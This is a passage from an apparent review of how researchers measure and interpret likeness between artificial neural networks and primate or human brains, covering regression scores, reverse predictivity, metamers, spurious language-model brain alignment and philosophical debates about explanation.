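Even a perfect match between two systems would not show what their activity represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem that Fodor raised in 1987. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. Intuitively, the pattern represents dogs and the horse caused a mistake. But because the pattern occurs with both, it might instead represent "a dog or a badly lit horse", in which case there was no mistake. If a second system responds to both animals in the same way, the two systems align perfectly, but their alignment doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

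One reply is that a pattern represents something if its function is to help the system deal with that thing. In older versions of this theory, functions come from evolution, which makes it hard to say how a language model could represent anything. The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that learning can also give a pattern its function, if the pattern reliably helps the system succeed. Landau and Keren therefore want researchers to trace how the rest of a network uses a pattern. They argue that without this evidence, alignment shows only that networks trained on large data sets develop similar useful structures, not that they are converging on reality.

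The objection is strongest against the claim that these representations mirror the world. A neuroscientist can compare a network with a brain without settling that question. But to say that both represent dogs, the neuroscientist needs to know that both use the shared pattern for the same thing, and a score based only on similar activity can't establish that.

### Training far from human data

At CCN 2025, a computational neuroscience conference, the organisers of one session asked which experiments could settle whether unshared features matter for understanding the brain. Bosch and colleagues propose training networks whose data, goals and architectures are much further from human ones, to find where alignment fails. They mention smell and echolocation as neglected sources of data.

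In a preliminary analysis, Chen and Bonner compared networks trained on separate collections of objects, complex scenes, faces and places. The networks still had some dimensions in common, and these were again the most brain-like. The result favours universality, but all the networks were trained on natural images and had the same architecture and objective.

A stronger test might be to train a large network on the echoes a bat hears, with goals such as catching insects and avoiding branches. Researchers could then compare it with a vision network by giving one echoes and the other photographs of the same places. If systems align because they are converging on reality, these two networks should become more alike as both improve. If systems align because their constraints overlap, the two should represent solid obstacles similarly but much else differently. The echo network should also resemble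 a bat's brain more than a human one.

Both sides would have to state their predictions in advance. Huh and colleagues exempt systems with a narrow purpose or too little information, so they could dismiss an echo network that failed to align on those grounds. Bosch and colleagues say that very different systems can have constraints that overlap "on a deeper structural level", so they could explain away an echo network that did align. The network would need to be good at many tasks, and researchers would need to judge how far its constraints overlap with human ones before measuring the alignment. They would also need untrained networks for comparison, and a collection large enough to reveal differences in detail.

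## How likeness between a network and a brain is measured

Any claim that a network resembles a brain depends on how researchers compared them. Researchers can read every unit in a network exactly, but they can record only a small sample of a brain's neurons, and no unit corresponds to a particular neuron. So they mainly use two methods, either predicting the neurons' responses from the units' activity or checking whether pictures that produce similar activity in the network also do so in the brain.

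### Predicting neurons from units

*Forward predictivity* is how well a network's activity predicts a brain's. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* describes a common procedure. Researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network. For each electrode in the monkey's brain, a program then finds the weights that best turn the activity of one layer of the network into the recorded response:

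predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the activities of the layer's n units for one picture. The weights w and the constant b are the same for every picture, and the network itself doesn't change. The program then applies the formula to pictures it didn't use for fitting. The score is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses to these new pictures.

The new pictures matter because a layer may have more units than there are pictures. With 1,000 weights and 500 pictures, the program could usually match every recorded response exactly, random variation included, and still fail on the next picture. Many studies also use *ridge regression*, which picks the weights that give the lowest value of

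sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights

A larger λ keeps the weights smaller, which makes it harder to fit random variation.

A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one viewing to the next, so even a perfect model would make errors. The best score any model could reach is the *noise ceiling*. To estimate it, researchers show some pictures many times and correlate a neuron's average response in half of the repeats with its average in the other half. Suppose this correlation is 0.64. A model that perfectly predicted the neuron's true average response to every picture would correlate at √0.64 = 0.8 with either half. If another model correlates at 0.6, dividing by this ceiling gives a corrected score of 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. Squaring this gives 0.56, so the model explains about 56% of the *variance* (the variation in the neuron's response from picture to picture) that a perfect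 model could explain.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* used recordings from two macaques that had seen each of 100 test pictures about 30 times. The median noise ceilings were 0.71 for one monkey and 0.83 for the other. The analysis kept only the 298 of 576 recording sites with a reliability above 0.3. Scores like these therefore describe only the neurons that respond consistently.

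Two networks can also make identical predictions of a neuron's activity while storing the information differently. One network may have a single unit that behaves just like the neuron, while in another the prediction requires a small contribution from every unit. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) distinguishes these cases by limiting how many units the regression can use. In V2, an early visual area, the networks differed mainly in how much their few best units could predict. Allowing more units improved the predictions by about the same amount for all the networks.

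### Comparing tables of dissimilarities

The second method, *representational similarity analysis*, doesn't fit any weights. Researchers take the pattern of activity that each picture produces across all the recorded neurons, and calculate how different every two patterns are:

dissimilarity of pictures i and j = 1 − correlation between pattern i and pattern j

They make the same table for the network. The score is the correlation between the entries of the two tables.

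Suppose the pictures show a cat, a dog and a car. In the brain, the dissimilarity is 0.2 for cat and dog, 0.9 for cat and car, and 0.8 for dog and car. In the network, the three values are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. The two lists correlate at 0.96, because in both systems the responses to the cat and the dog are similar to each other and different from the response to the car. Real studies use far more pictures, and a set of 1,000 pictures gives 499,500 pairs.

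Researchers can use the tables to compare systems of any size, since neither system's units appear in the final comparison. But every unit affects the network's table, even if the brain has nothing like it, whereas regression can give an irrelevant unit a weight of zero.

Both methods give more weight to strong signals. *Representation Biases* tested how misleading this can be, using networks whose computations were known in advance. Simple features produced strong activity, while more complex computations often produced only weak activity. A model could therefore score well by matching the simple features while missing a computation that the system needs. *Convolutional networks can model the functional modulation of the MEG responses* calls such scores "at best only a rough indication" of likeness, and adds that a poor score doesn't show what is wrong with the model.

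### More accurate networks and the brain

Regression became a standard tool of vision research after a 2014 macaque study by Daniel Yamins and colleagues. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, a late stage of the visual pathway that helps monkeys and people recognise objects. According to Linsley and colleagues, a network trained to name objects predicted the neurons' responses better than a network trained directly to predict them. This suggested that the task of recognising objects had helped shape IT. Later studies, which *STSBench* summarises, found that a network's early layers best predict early visual areas and its later layers best predict IT.

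*Brain-Score* is an online leaderboard that uses this method. Anyone can submit a network, and the organisers test it on private data from dozens of experiments on brains and behaviour. According to slides from a seminar at the Swiss university EPFL (2025), the aim is a single model that predicts all the data, instead of a separate model for each experiment.

Linsley and colleagues used three benchmarks to show that greater accuracy no longer brings networks closer to primate vision:

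- On Brain-Score's IT recordings, the best networks improved until they named about 70% of the pictures correctly in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At that point they explained about half of the variance. More accurate networks explained less.
- In a second set of IT recordings, monkeys looked at different parts of each picture. The researchers tested hundreds of networks, 111 of which were as accurate as people and 4 more accurate. Predictions again improved at first and then got worse. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that outperformed people, predicted the neurons about as well as a small network from 2019.
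- In an online game, people marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. The best-matching network explained about half of the variance in these marks, and the match dropped steeply in more accurate networks. Some of them relied on backgrounds or even on watermarks.

There were earlier signs of the same problem. *Quantifying the Brain Predictivity of Artificial Neural Networks With Nonlinear Response Mapping* compared eight image-recognition networks and found that the newer ones did not predict neurons' responses better. The study predicted the responses with a small neural network instead of linear regression, so the lack of progress wasn't just due to the limits of a linear method.

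These comparisons are between existing networks that differ in many ways at once, so they don't identify the cause of the decline. Among the less accurate networks, more training data went with better predictions of IT. Among the more accurate ones, neither size, architecture nor training data explained which networks predicted the brain better. Linsley and colleagues also trained networks to name objects while relying on the parts of the picture that people had marked. This training significantly improved the networks' predictions of IT. The decline is therefore not an unavoidable result of high accuracy, even though greater accuracy no longer makes networks more like the brain.

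### What a one-way score misses

A network can get a perfect forward score and still differ greatly from the brain. For example, a network might have three units, whose activities a, b and c vary independently and by the same amount. The two recorded neurons might have responses a + b and a − b.

The network predicts both neurons perfectly. The regression gives weights of 1, 1 and 0 for the first neuron and 1, −1 and 0 for the second. Since c has a weight of zero in both cases, it could be anything without affecting the score.

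Predicting in the other direction, from the two neurons to a, b and c, gives a different result. Adding the neurons' responses and dividing by 2 gives a, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 2 gives b. If a picture produces a = 3, b = 1 and c = 7, the neurons respond with 4 and 2, which is enough to calculate a and b but not c. The forward score is 100%, but the neurons explain 100% of a, 100% of b and 0% of c, an average of 67%.

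Comparing tables would have revealed that something was wrong. If researchers measure dissimilarity by squared distance, and the three units' activities have the same distribution, the two tables correlate at about 0.82 over a large number of pictures. Without c, the correlation would be exactly 1. But the correlation is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether the network or the brain has the extra feature.

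### Predicting the network from the brain

In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Canada applied this reverse test to real recordings. They used the responses of neurons in macaque IT to predict the activity of each unit in a network. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026.

The monkeys saw 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, chairs and planes, against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers also used 300 outlines, drawings and other artistic variations of the same objects. An earlier conference abstract, Muzellec and Kar's *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), describes recordings from 288 sites in two macaques. The monkeys had to tell two kinds of object apart, with 45 possible pairs.

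Networks with high forward scores explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses, but many of their units could not be predicted from the neurons at all. Muzellec and Kar found this asymmetry in several designs, from AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, to a vision transformer.

They then repeated the test with two monkeys, and each monkey's neurons predicted the other's about equally well. This control matters because an electrode array records only a few hundred sites, so a network's unit may be unpredictable simply because the electrodes missed the neurons that carry the same information. If small samples always produced lopsided results, the comparison between monkeys should have been lopsided too.

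The control doesn't completely remove the problem, because it compares one small sample of neurons with another. A network contributes all of its units, including any that resemble neurons a few millimetres from the nearest electrode. The regression also uses only weighted sums, so it would miss a unit that depends on the neurons in a more complicated way.

Behaviour provides separate evidence that the difference is real. Muzellec and Kar call the network units that IT predicts well "common" and those it predicts badly "unique". In their earlier analysis, the best-predicted tenth of a network's units were better than the worst-predicted tenth at predicting which pictures 80 people, and the monkeys, found easy or hard. One monkey's neurons also predicted human behaviour better if the other monkey's neurons predicted them well. If the electrodes had missed some neurons at random, there would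 be no obvious reason for the poorly predicted units to be worse at predicting behaviour.

In the abstract of a later talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec still calls networks the strongest available hypotheses about how the brain works. She also reports that making a network larger, or training it harder on one task, raised its forward score but lowered its reverse score. Training on several tasks that matter to an animal improved both.

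The scores also depend on what the monkeys are doing. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, showed two monkeys the same 1,320 pictures while they either just looked or had to identify objects, and compared 38 networks with recordings of the monkeys' neurons. Although the networks had been trained to recognise objects, they predicted the neurons slightly worse when the monkeys were identifying objects. The researchers also describe a drop in reverse predictivity, but their own test found no significant difference. In both directions, the drop was much larger for the neurons' response 170 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared than for their response at 70 to 100 milliseconds. By the later period, signals have had time to travel back and forth between brain areas, which most of these networks can't imitate.

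### Raising the reverse score

*Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) tested whether different training could reduce the asymmetry. It used one type of network that learns without labels by treating two altered versions of the same photograph as alike. The network's reverse score was only 12%.

They changed how evenly the network's activity was spread over its independent dimensions. If the dimensions are ranked by how much of the variance they account for, the share of the one at rank i is roughly proportional to

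1 / i^α

With α = 1, the second dimension has half the first dimension's share, and the tenth has a tenth of the first's. A larger α concentrates the activity in fewer dimensions. The researchers pushed α towards a chosen value by adding a penalty to the training objective. In the networks with the largest α, the reverse score rose to 29%.

They combined the two directions with a formula from Muzellec and Kar:

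combined score = 2 × forward × reverse / (forward + reverse)

This score is high only if the forward and reverse scores are both high. In the example with a, b and c, a forward score of 100% and a reverse score of 67% combine to 80%. A network that consisted only of a would have a reverse score of 100%, but it would explain only half of the variance in each neuron, so its combined score would be 67%.

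Kostousov and colleagues' combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. They describe the loss in forward predictivity as modest, but their rounded figures imply that predictivity fell to about a third, probably from half or more. The reverse score also kept rising after α passed 1, roughly the value other researchers had measured in visual cortex. The network may therefore have become easier to predict mainly because it became simpler rather than more like a brain. The experiment covered only one layer of one type of network.

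### Treating a network as another animal

Brains differ even within a species, so a network shouldn't be expected to match any one brain exactly. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing networks with brains in the same way as brains with each other. The method uses the *inter-animal transform class*, the strictest set of mathematical functions that still predicts one animal's brain responses from another's as accurately as possible. With these functions, researchers should be able to predict an animal's responses from a good model's, and the model's from the animal's, as well as they could between two animals of the same species.

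Choosing the functions is difficult. Functions that are too strict, such as those that pair each neuron with a single counterpart, make even two animals of the same species look different. Functions that are too flexible can make different brain areas look alike. With a good choice, the same area should look similar in two animals but different from other areas.

Thobani and colleagues first tested several transforms on copies of a network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. The copies matched closely before each layer's curve, the fixed function that a unit applies to its total input, but less closely after it. The researchers therefore built a transform that approximately undoes the curve, applies a weighted sum and then reapplies the curve. In recordings from 31 mice, this transform predicted one mouse's neural activity from that of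 other mice better than ordinary regression did, and much better than matching individual neurons did. In human brain scans, it did no better than ridge regression, perhaps because each measurement averages over many neurons.

They then used ridge regression to compare networks with the human scans. The networks predicted the brain's responses about equally well, but the brain's responses predicted some networks much better than others. A *topographic* network scored best. Its units have positions on an imaginary sheet, and its training favours similar responses in neighbouring units, as tends to happen with neighbouring neurons in visual cortex.

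Judging by their published list of designs, Muzellec and Kar didn't test a topographic network. The two studies agree that reverse scores reveal differences that don't show up in forward scores. Their conclusions differ mainly in emphasis. Muzellec and Kar stress how much of a typical network can't be predicted from the brain, while Thobani and colleagues stress that one kind of network does better than others. The topographic network was the most brain-like of those Thobani and colleagues compared, but that doesn't mean it resembled a person's brain as closely as another person's brain would. They say they still need to investigate how recording only some of the neurons affects predictions from brain to network.

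Jenelle Feather and colleagues proposed the *NeuroAI Turing test* in 2025, based on a similar idea. Alan Turing's original test asks whether people can distinguish a machine's behaviour from a person's. The new test also requires that a model's internal activity differ from a brain's no more than one brain's activity differs from another's. It is a proposed standard rather than a particular experiment, so its results would depend on which functions researchers use for the comparison.

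### Metamers

All of these scores depend on stimuli that researchers chose in advance, usually photographs. In photographs, many features occur together, such as fur and ears, so two systems can respond alike for different reasons. Researchers can separate the features by making stimuli that contain one without the other.

*Metamers* are stimuli that differ physically but have the same effect on a system. A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light, because both affect the receptors in the human eye in the same way. In the example with a, b and c, two pictures that differ only in c are metamers for the neurons but not for the network.

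Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks that recognise images or sounds. They started with noise and, keeping the network's weights fixed, adjusted the noise by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a natural picture or recording. They then asked people to identify the result. If the network ignored the same differences as people do, a metamer of a dog would look like a dog to them.

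People could often recognise metamers made for early layers, but those made for late layers often looked or sounded like noise to them. Other networks often failed to recognise these late-layer metamers too, so each network was insensitive to some differences that mattered to other networks. Some changes to training, such as adding pictures altered to mislead the network, made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less well than the network did.

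How well people could recognise a network's metamers had little to do with how well the network predicted brain activity. Regression on photographs had therefore missed a difference that people could easily see. Metamers may also exaggerate differences, because they are highly artificial. A network that classifies noise as a dog may still work much like the brain on anything an animal would normally see.

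Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons*, also doubt that high scores on natural pictures show a shared mechanism. They exaggerate the features that a model associates with a particular neuron, and report that this reveals previously hidden differences between models and brains.

### Sentence length and position in language scores

Researchers apply the same regression to language by giving a language model the sentences that people read or hear in a brain scanner. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models on three data sets. The best was GPT2-XL, a 2019 model trained to predict the next word. On one data set, it explained 100% of the variance that the noise ceiling allowed. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, which the team took as evidence that prediction shapes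 how people understand language. Some models did surprisingly well even with random weights, which suggested that their architecture alone made them brain-like.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the data, mainly the data set with the perfect score. In that data set, people had read passages of three or four sentences, with one scan after each sentence. The original study had split the sentences at random between fitting and testing, so sentences from the same passage were often in both groups. Brain activity changes slowly, and scans taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. A model can therefore score well just by treating neighbouring sentences as similar.

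To show how much this mattered, the researchers built a model that represented only which sentences came close together in the same passage, with no information about the words. It predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL did.

A simple model could in principle predict different parts of the brain activity from those that GPT2-XL predicts. The researchers measured the overlap with this formula:

share accounted for = 1 − (both together − simple model alone) / language model alone

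Each term is the share of variance explained. If the language model explains 10%, the simple model 8% and the two together 12%, the language model adds 4 percentage points to the simple model. That is 40% of the language model's own score, so the simple model accounts for the other 60%. The model of time alone accounted for 82% and 63% of the language model's score in the data set's two experiments.

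The researchers then kept whole passages together, so that no passage appeared in both groups. This nearly reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, with the middle layers going from worst to best.

With this fairer test, sentence length and position in the passage accounted for everything that the untrained GPT2-XL predicted. Once these were included, the network didn't significantly improve the prediction for any part of the brain's language areas. A network with random weights carries information about length and position without having learned any language. The researchers summed its activity over the words in each sentence, and because the average activity was above zero, longer sentences produced larger totals. GPT2-XL's position labels also indicate where a sentence comes in the passage.

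Length and position explained much of the trained network's score. Most of the rest came from *static word embeddings*, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every sentence. Sentence structure and the meaning of each word in context explained a small additional amount.

In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to all three data sets and to newer models. With randomly divided data, the model of time alone accounted for more than 80% of GPT2-XL's score in one data set, more than 50% in another and nearly 100% in the third. When they kept passages, sentences and stories whole, models like GPT2-XL no longer had a consistent advantage over other architectures. Simple features such as position and the rate at which words appeared did about as well as trained models.

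The criticism also applies to later work that used the same data and random division, such as a study by Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues. That study found that a model trained on about as much text as a child hears already predicts brain activity well. Such a model may still be good at language, but its brain score is weaker evidence than it seemed.

Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that many studies divide their data properly and check for simple explanations. Some of the original findings also survived. GPT2-XL's score fell when passages stayed whole but remained well above zero, and models that use context still predicted brain activity better than static word embeddings did.

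*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports on people who listened to stories in Mandarin, English or French. In all three languages, language models predicted activity in many parts of the brain, including the classical language areas, so the match is not limited to one language or to Schrimpf's data sets. But if the match arose because models and brains both predict the next word, the layers that best matched the brain should have followed the pattern of *surprisal*, a measure of how unexpected each word is. They did not, nor did they follow a measure of how strongly each layer compresses information. The match may come mostly from the meanings of individual words, which a model and a listener can share even if they process sentences differently.

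## Whether a network that predicts the brain explains it

Researchers often treat a network's success at predicting brain activity as evidence that it works like the brain. This evidence is weaker if many systems that work differently from the brain would predict its activity just as well.

### An invalid inference

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, put the reasoning they found in published studies into formal logic. It amounts to this:

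1. If a network works like the brain, it will predict the brain's activity.
2. This network predicts the brain's activity.
3. So this network works like the brain.

The first two statements can be true while the third is false. Inferring the third from the first two is a mistake that logicians call *affirming the consequent*. For example, rain makes a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because someone may have washed it.

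The argument becomes valid if the first statement is reversed to say that anything that predicts the brain works like it, but that premise is false. Guest and Martin cite a cautionary demonstration in which the activity of neurons in a mouse's brain correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency. They also point out that researchers don't accept what follows from the reversed premise, which is that a network that does something very unlike a person can't match human data. For example, changes too small for people to notice can make a network label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. Researchers usually respond by proposing to change the network or its training. They keep the earlier match as evidence that the network works like the brain, so the failure hardly counts against that claim.

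Guest and Martin trace the problem to multiple realization, which means that different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. A clockwork clock and a digital one can look the same from outside, and someone who inferred from this that they work the same way could wrongly conclude that the digital clock needs winding.

They still regard networks as useful models, but want researchers to say which properties of a network they think correspond to a mechanism in the brain, and then test that proposal with brain data.

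### Prediction as evidence

If a network predicts brain activity well, that is evidence that it works like the brain, but it isn't proof. The evidence is weaker the more often networks that work differently from the brain predict its activity equally well.

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 models work like the brain in the respect that interests us, so a model picked at random has a 0.2 probability of being one of them. Suppose also that 90% of those 200 pass a certain prediction test. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

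| Share of unlike models that pass | Alike and pass | Unlike and pass | Probability that a passing model is alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 180 | 640 | 180 / 820 = 0.22 |
| 10% | 180 | 80 | 180 / 260 = 0.69 |

Passing the easy test barely changes the probability, while passing the hard one more than triples it. Even ten independent passes on easy tests would raise the probability from 0.2 to only 0.45, because each pass multiplies the odds of likeness by just 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. Real benchmarks are rarely independent, because they often use similar pictures and the same kind of regression.

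Guest and Martin warn that probabilities don't remove their objection, because a probabilistic argument also needs premises that hold in the real world. Here, researchers need some idea of how often models unlike the brain still predict it well, which they can get by testing models they know to be unlike it. When Feghhi and colleagues did this with a model that represented only which sentences came close together, it predicted brain scans better than GPT2-XL did. That test was clearly easy, and the same success would count for more with a fairer division of the data.

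### The case for controlled experiments

In 2023, Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues published a critique of deep neural networks (DNNs) as models of human vision. *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, replies to the many researchers who commented on the critique. It calls for what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls *severe* tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false. The hard test in the table is the severe one.

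Critics mainly object to prediction scores based on photographs. An animal's shape and texture occur together in photographs, so network units that respond to texture can predict neurons that respond to shape. Even a perfect score wouldn't show which feature produced it. A controlled experiment varies one feature at a time, as Geirhos and colleagues did when they put an elephant's skin texture on an image of a cat.

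Bowers and colleagues cite several findings that make high prediction scores less impressive. Predictions of brain activity become much worse when the test pictures differ in kind from those used to fit the regression. Networks can also learn to classify pictures by a single pixel if experimenters plant one in the training images. In three data sets from the 2021 language study by Schrimpf and colleagues, even a perfect model could have explained only 4% to 10% of the activity. The study's models also predicted activity outside the brain's language areas, in some analyses better than inside them.

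Sexton and Love went beyond correlation by replacing the activity in one layer of a network with recorded brain activity, converted by a weighted sum, and checking whether the network could still recognise objects. It did better than chance, which they took as evidence of similar representations. Bowers and colleagues reply that accuracy fell from about 80% to below 10% in one experiment, and from about 58% to below 2% in another. They add that a conversion could turn the brain's information about shape into the network's information about texture, so even a causal effect doesn't prove that the representations match.

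Several commentators accused Bowers and colleagues of wanting to abandon networks, which they deny. They recommend training networks on better data and tasks, and using other kinds of model too. They acknowledge that networks have had some successes in controlled experiments. For example, networks trained to name photographs were sensitive to many of the features of an object's outline that psychologists consider important for recognition. This surprised Bowers and colleagues, who repeated the experiment and got the same result.

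The sharpest disagreement is about whether a model of vision has to work on photographs. Many commentators think so, and two of them, Love and Mok, dismiss the alternatives as toy models for toy problems. Bowers and colleagues point to JIM, a network from 1992 that recognises only simple line drawings. JIM reproduces people's sensitivity to how an object's parts are arranged, and standard networks don't. JIM would do badly on Brain-Score, though it may not be possible to test it there.

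A controlled experiment can show a specific way in which a network differs from people, which no overall score can do. But if one network fails, others may not. Standard networks failed a test of whether they recognize objects by shape, as people do, rather than by texture. Similar networks trained on different pictures largely passed it.

### A research programme judged by its results

Doerig and colleagues think it is a mistake to judge the whole approach by the failures of existing networks. They borrow the idea of a *research programme* from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who studied how scientific theories survive contrary evidence. Such a programme has a core of assumptions that its members don't test directly, surrounded by a belt of hypotheses that they do test and change.

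When the planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws, which were in the core, and looked for an unseen planet. This meant changing only their assumption about the number of planets, which was in the belt. A programme is *progressive* if this habit leads to new predictions and some of them come true, and *degenerating* if its members only keep repairing it. Physicists eventually replaced Newton's laws with general relativity, when keeping them no longer produced anything useful.

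The core of this programme is the claim that brain science needs complex models made of many simple interacting parts, and that artificial networks are a suitable language for writing them. The belt contains claims about particular architectures, data, objectives and learning rules. On this view, researchers who respond to a misclassified panda by changing the training data are doing normal science. Doerig and colleagues exclude work that merely fits a network built by engineers to brain data, with no biological hypothesis.

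The argument answers Guest and Martin's complaint about failures only if the programme is progressive, as Doerig and colleagues say it is. In their favour, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network in 2019 to predict how visual neurons would respond to new kinds of stimulus. According to Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, its predictions were much better than those of traditional models. Bowers and colleagues reply that networks have rarely made a counterintuitive prediction that a controlled experiment then confirmed.

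A research programme can flourish even if some of its models are wrong. Astronomers could rely on Newton's laws and still be wrong about where to look for a planet. Similarly, networks could be the right way to express theories of vision even if the network with the highest score today is the wrong theory.

### What an explanation has to capture

Part of the dispute is about what "explain" means. The philosopher Carl Craver distinguishes models that describe a phenomenon from models that identify the parts, activities and organisation that produce it. He and David Kaplan proposed that a model explains a phenomenon only if its parts map onto those of the real mechanism. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) describes a looser condition, which Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024 because Craver and Kaplan's seemed to require too direct a match. The looser condition allows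 for abstraction, so the model's internal structure need not be identical to the brain's. Cao and Yamins think some layered image-recognition networks meet this condition as models of the primate visual pathway.

Colaço, Craver and colleagues advise researchers to say which features of a model they attribute to the brain. Nobody claims that a layer has as many units as a brain area has neurons. A researcher might claim that the brain processes pictures in the same order of stages as the model, without claiming that it learns by backpropagation. Evidence against backpropagation in the brain would not count against that claim. A model can also explain some features of the brain and not others, such as the order of the stages but not what happens at each one.

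Other philosophers worry that nobody can understand the models. Mazviita Chirimuuta compares two ways of working out an arm movement from activity in the brain's motor cortex. A method from 1986 is simple but rests on false assumptions, while a network from 2012 is accurate but hard to understand. She concludes that neuroscientists have to give up understanding to gain accuracy.

Crook and Kästner reply in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that understanding a model is different from using it to understand the brain. A complicated model may be hard to interpret and still teach us more than a simple one, once someone has interpreted it and combined the results with other evidence. This answers the objection in principle, but it also means that a network explains little until someone has done that work.

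### Hard tasks and few solutions

Cao and Yamins also offer a reason to expect networks and brains to be alike. Much like Huh and colleagues, they argue that harder tasks leave fewer solutions for a network of a given size, a relationship they call *contravariance*. The two networks that drew the same skull in such different ways don't contradict this, because drawing one picture is an easy task.

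Cao and Yamins presented the idea informally. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version of it for networks with similar layered designs. They distinguish two kinds of match. In a *weak* match, weighted sums of one network's units reproduce the other's, as in regression. In a *strong* match, each unit matches its own counterpart in the other network, apart from a change of scale.

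An example shows how the curve in each unit connects the two. Suppose the two units in network A have totals x and y before the curve, and those in network B have totals x + y and x − y. The match is weak, because B's totals are weighted sums of A's. Each unit then turns negative totals into zero. The results for four inputs are:

| x, y | A's two units | B's first unit |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
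| 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |

No weighted sum of A's units, with or without a constant, can produce B's column. The first row forces the constant to be 0, and the next two rows force both weights to be 0, but then the sum would also be 0 in the last row, where B's column is not. The curve has turned a difference between individual units into a difference regression can detect. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two neighbouring layers both match weakly, the units the task uses must match one to one.

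The difficulty of the task determines how many units this covers. If a task can't be done to a given accuracy with fewer than 900 useful units in a layer, and the layer has 1,000, then at least 90% of them have exact counterparts. If the task needs only 300, the theorem guarantees 30%. Under a second set of theorems, if two networks match weakly at the final layer and both are minimal solutions to a hard enough task, the match extends back through all the earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions, since real networks never match exactly. They conclude that the convergence seen in experiments is "probably mathematically inevitable".

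The theorems are weaker evidence about brains than this suggests, because they apply to networks with no spare units, and engineers usually build networks much larger than they need. Muzellec and Kar found that a monkey's neurons can't predict many of a network's units, as one would expect if the monkey's task didn't require those units. Nobody has shown that the brain is a minimal solution either, or that naming photographs is the task that shaped it. If it had been, greater accuracy at naming photographs should keep making networks more like the brain, but Linsley and colleagues found that it no longer does. The few-solutions argument is a reason to look for convergence, but researchers still need to check whether the network and the brain have the same task and similar constraints.

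### Explaining why rather than how

A network might explain *why* the brain has some feature without explaining *how* the brain produces it. Nancy Kanwisher, Meenakshi Khosla and Katharina Dobs defended this use of networks in 2023. Doerig and colleagues describe a similar approach, which tries to explain why a brain region responds as it does by finding the objective a network must be trained on to develop the same response. Researchers train similar networks on different tasks and check which networks acquire the feature. If only one task produces it, that task may be why the brain has the feature.

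Three examples that Bowers and colleagues discuss show how much the comparison networks matter:

- People make characteristic mistakes about how glossy a surface is. Storrs and colleagues found that networks trained without labels made similar mistakes, while networks trained with labels did not. This suggests that people learn about gloss without anyone telling them the answers.
- People see colours in categories, such as red and orange. De Vries and colleagues found similar categories in a network trained to name objects, but not in one trained to classify scenes. This seemed to show that recognising objects produces the categories, but an untrained network also had them to some degree.
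- Turning a picture upside down makes faces harder to recognise, more so than other objects. Networks show a similar effect for faces, but also for birds if they train on equal numbers of pictures of each. This suggests that the effect comes from expertise. Yet human experts on another category still have more trouble with upside-down faces. Yovel and colleagues suggest that birdwatchers remain more expert at faces than at birds, which experimenters could test.

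These explanations don't require the network and the brain to use the same mechanism, so Guest and Martin's objection applies less to them. But they show only that a task is enough to produce a feature in a certain kind of network. The brain may have acquired the same feature for another reason, such as natural selection in earlier generations.

### Removing the heads that resemble the brain

If the parts of a network that most resemble the brain are the parts it needs to perform its task, removing them should ruin its performance. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested this in language models. An *attention head* is a component that controls how much information flows from each earlier token to the current one. Llama-3.1-70B, the first model the paper examined, has 5,120 heads.

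In the task, people saw seven icons arranged in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth from four options. Here the answer is B, because the sequence repeats AAAB. The task used eight patterns, and the original experiment recruited 25 adults for five sessions each. The models received three solved examples and then a sequence of words instead of icons, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat".

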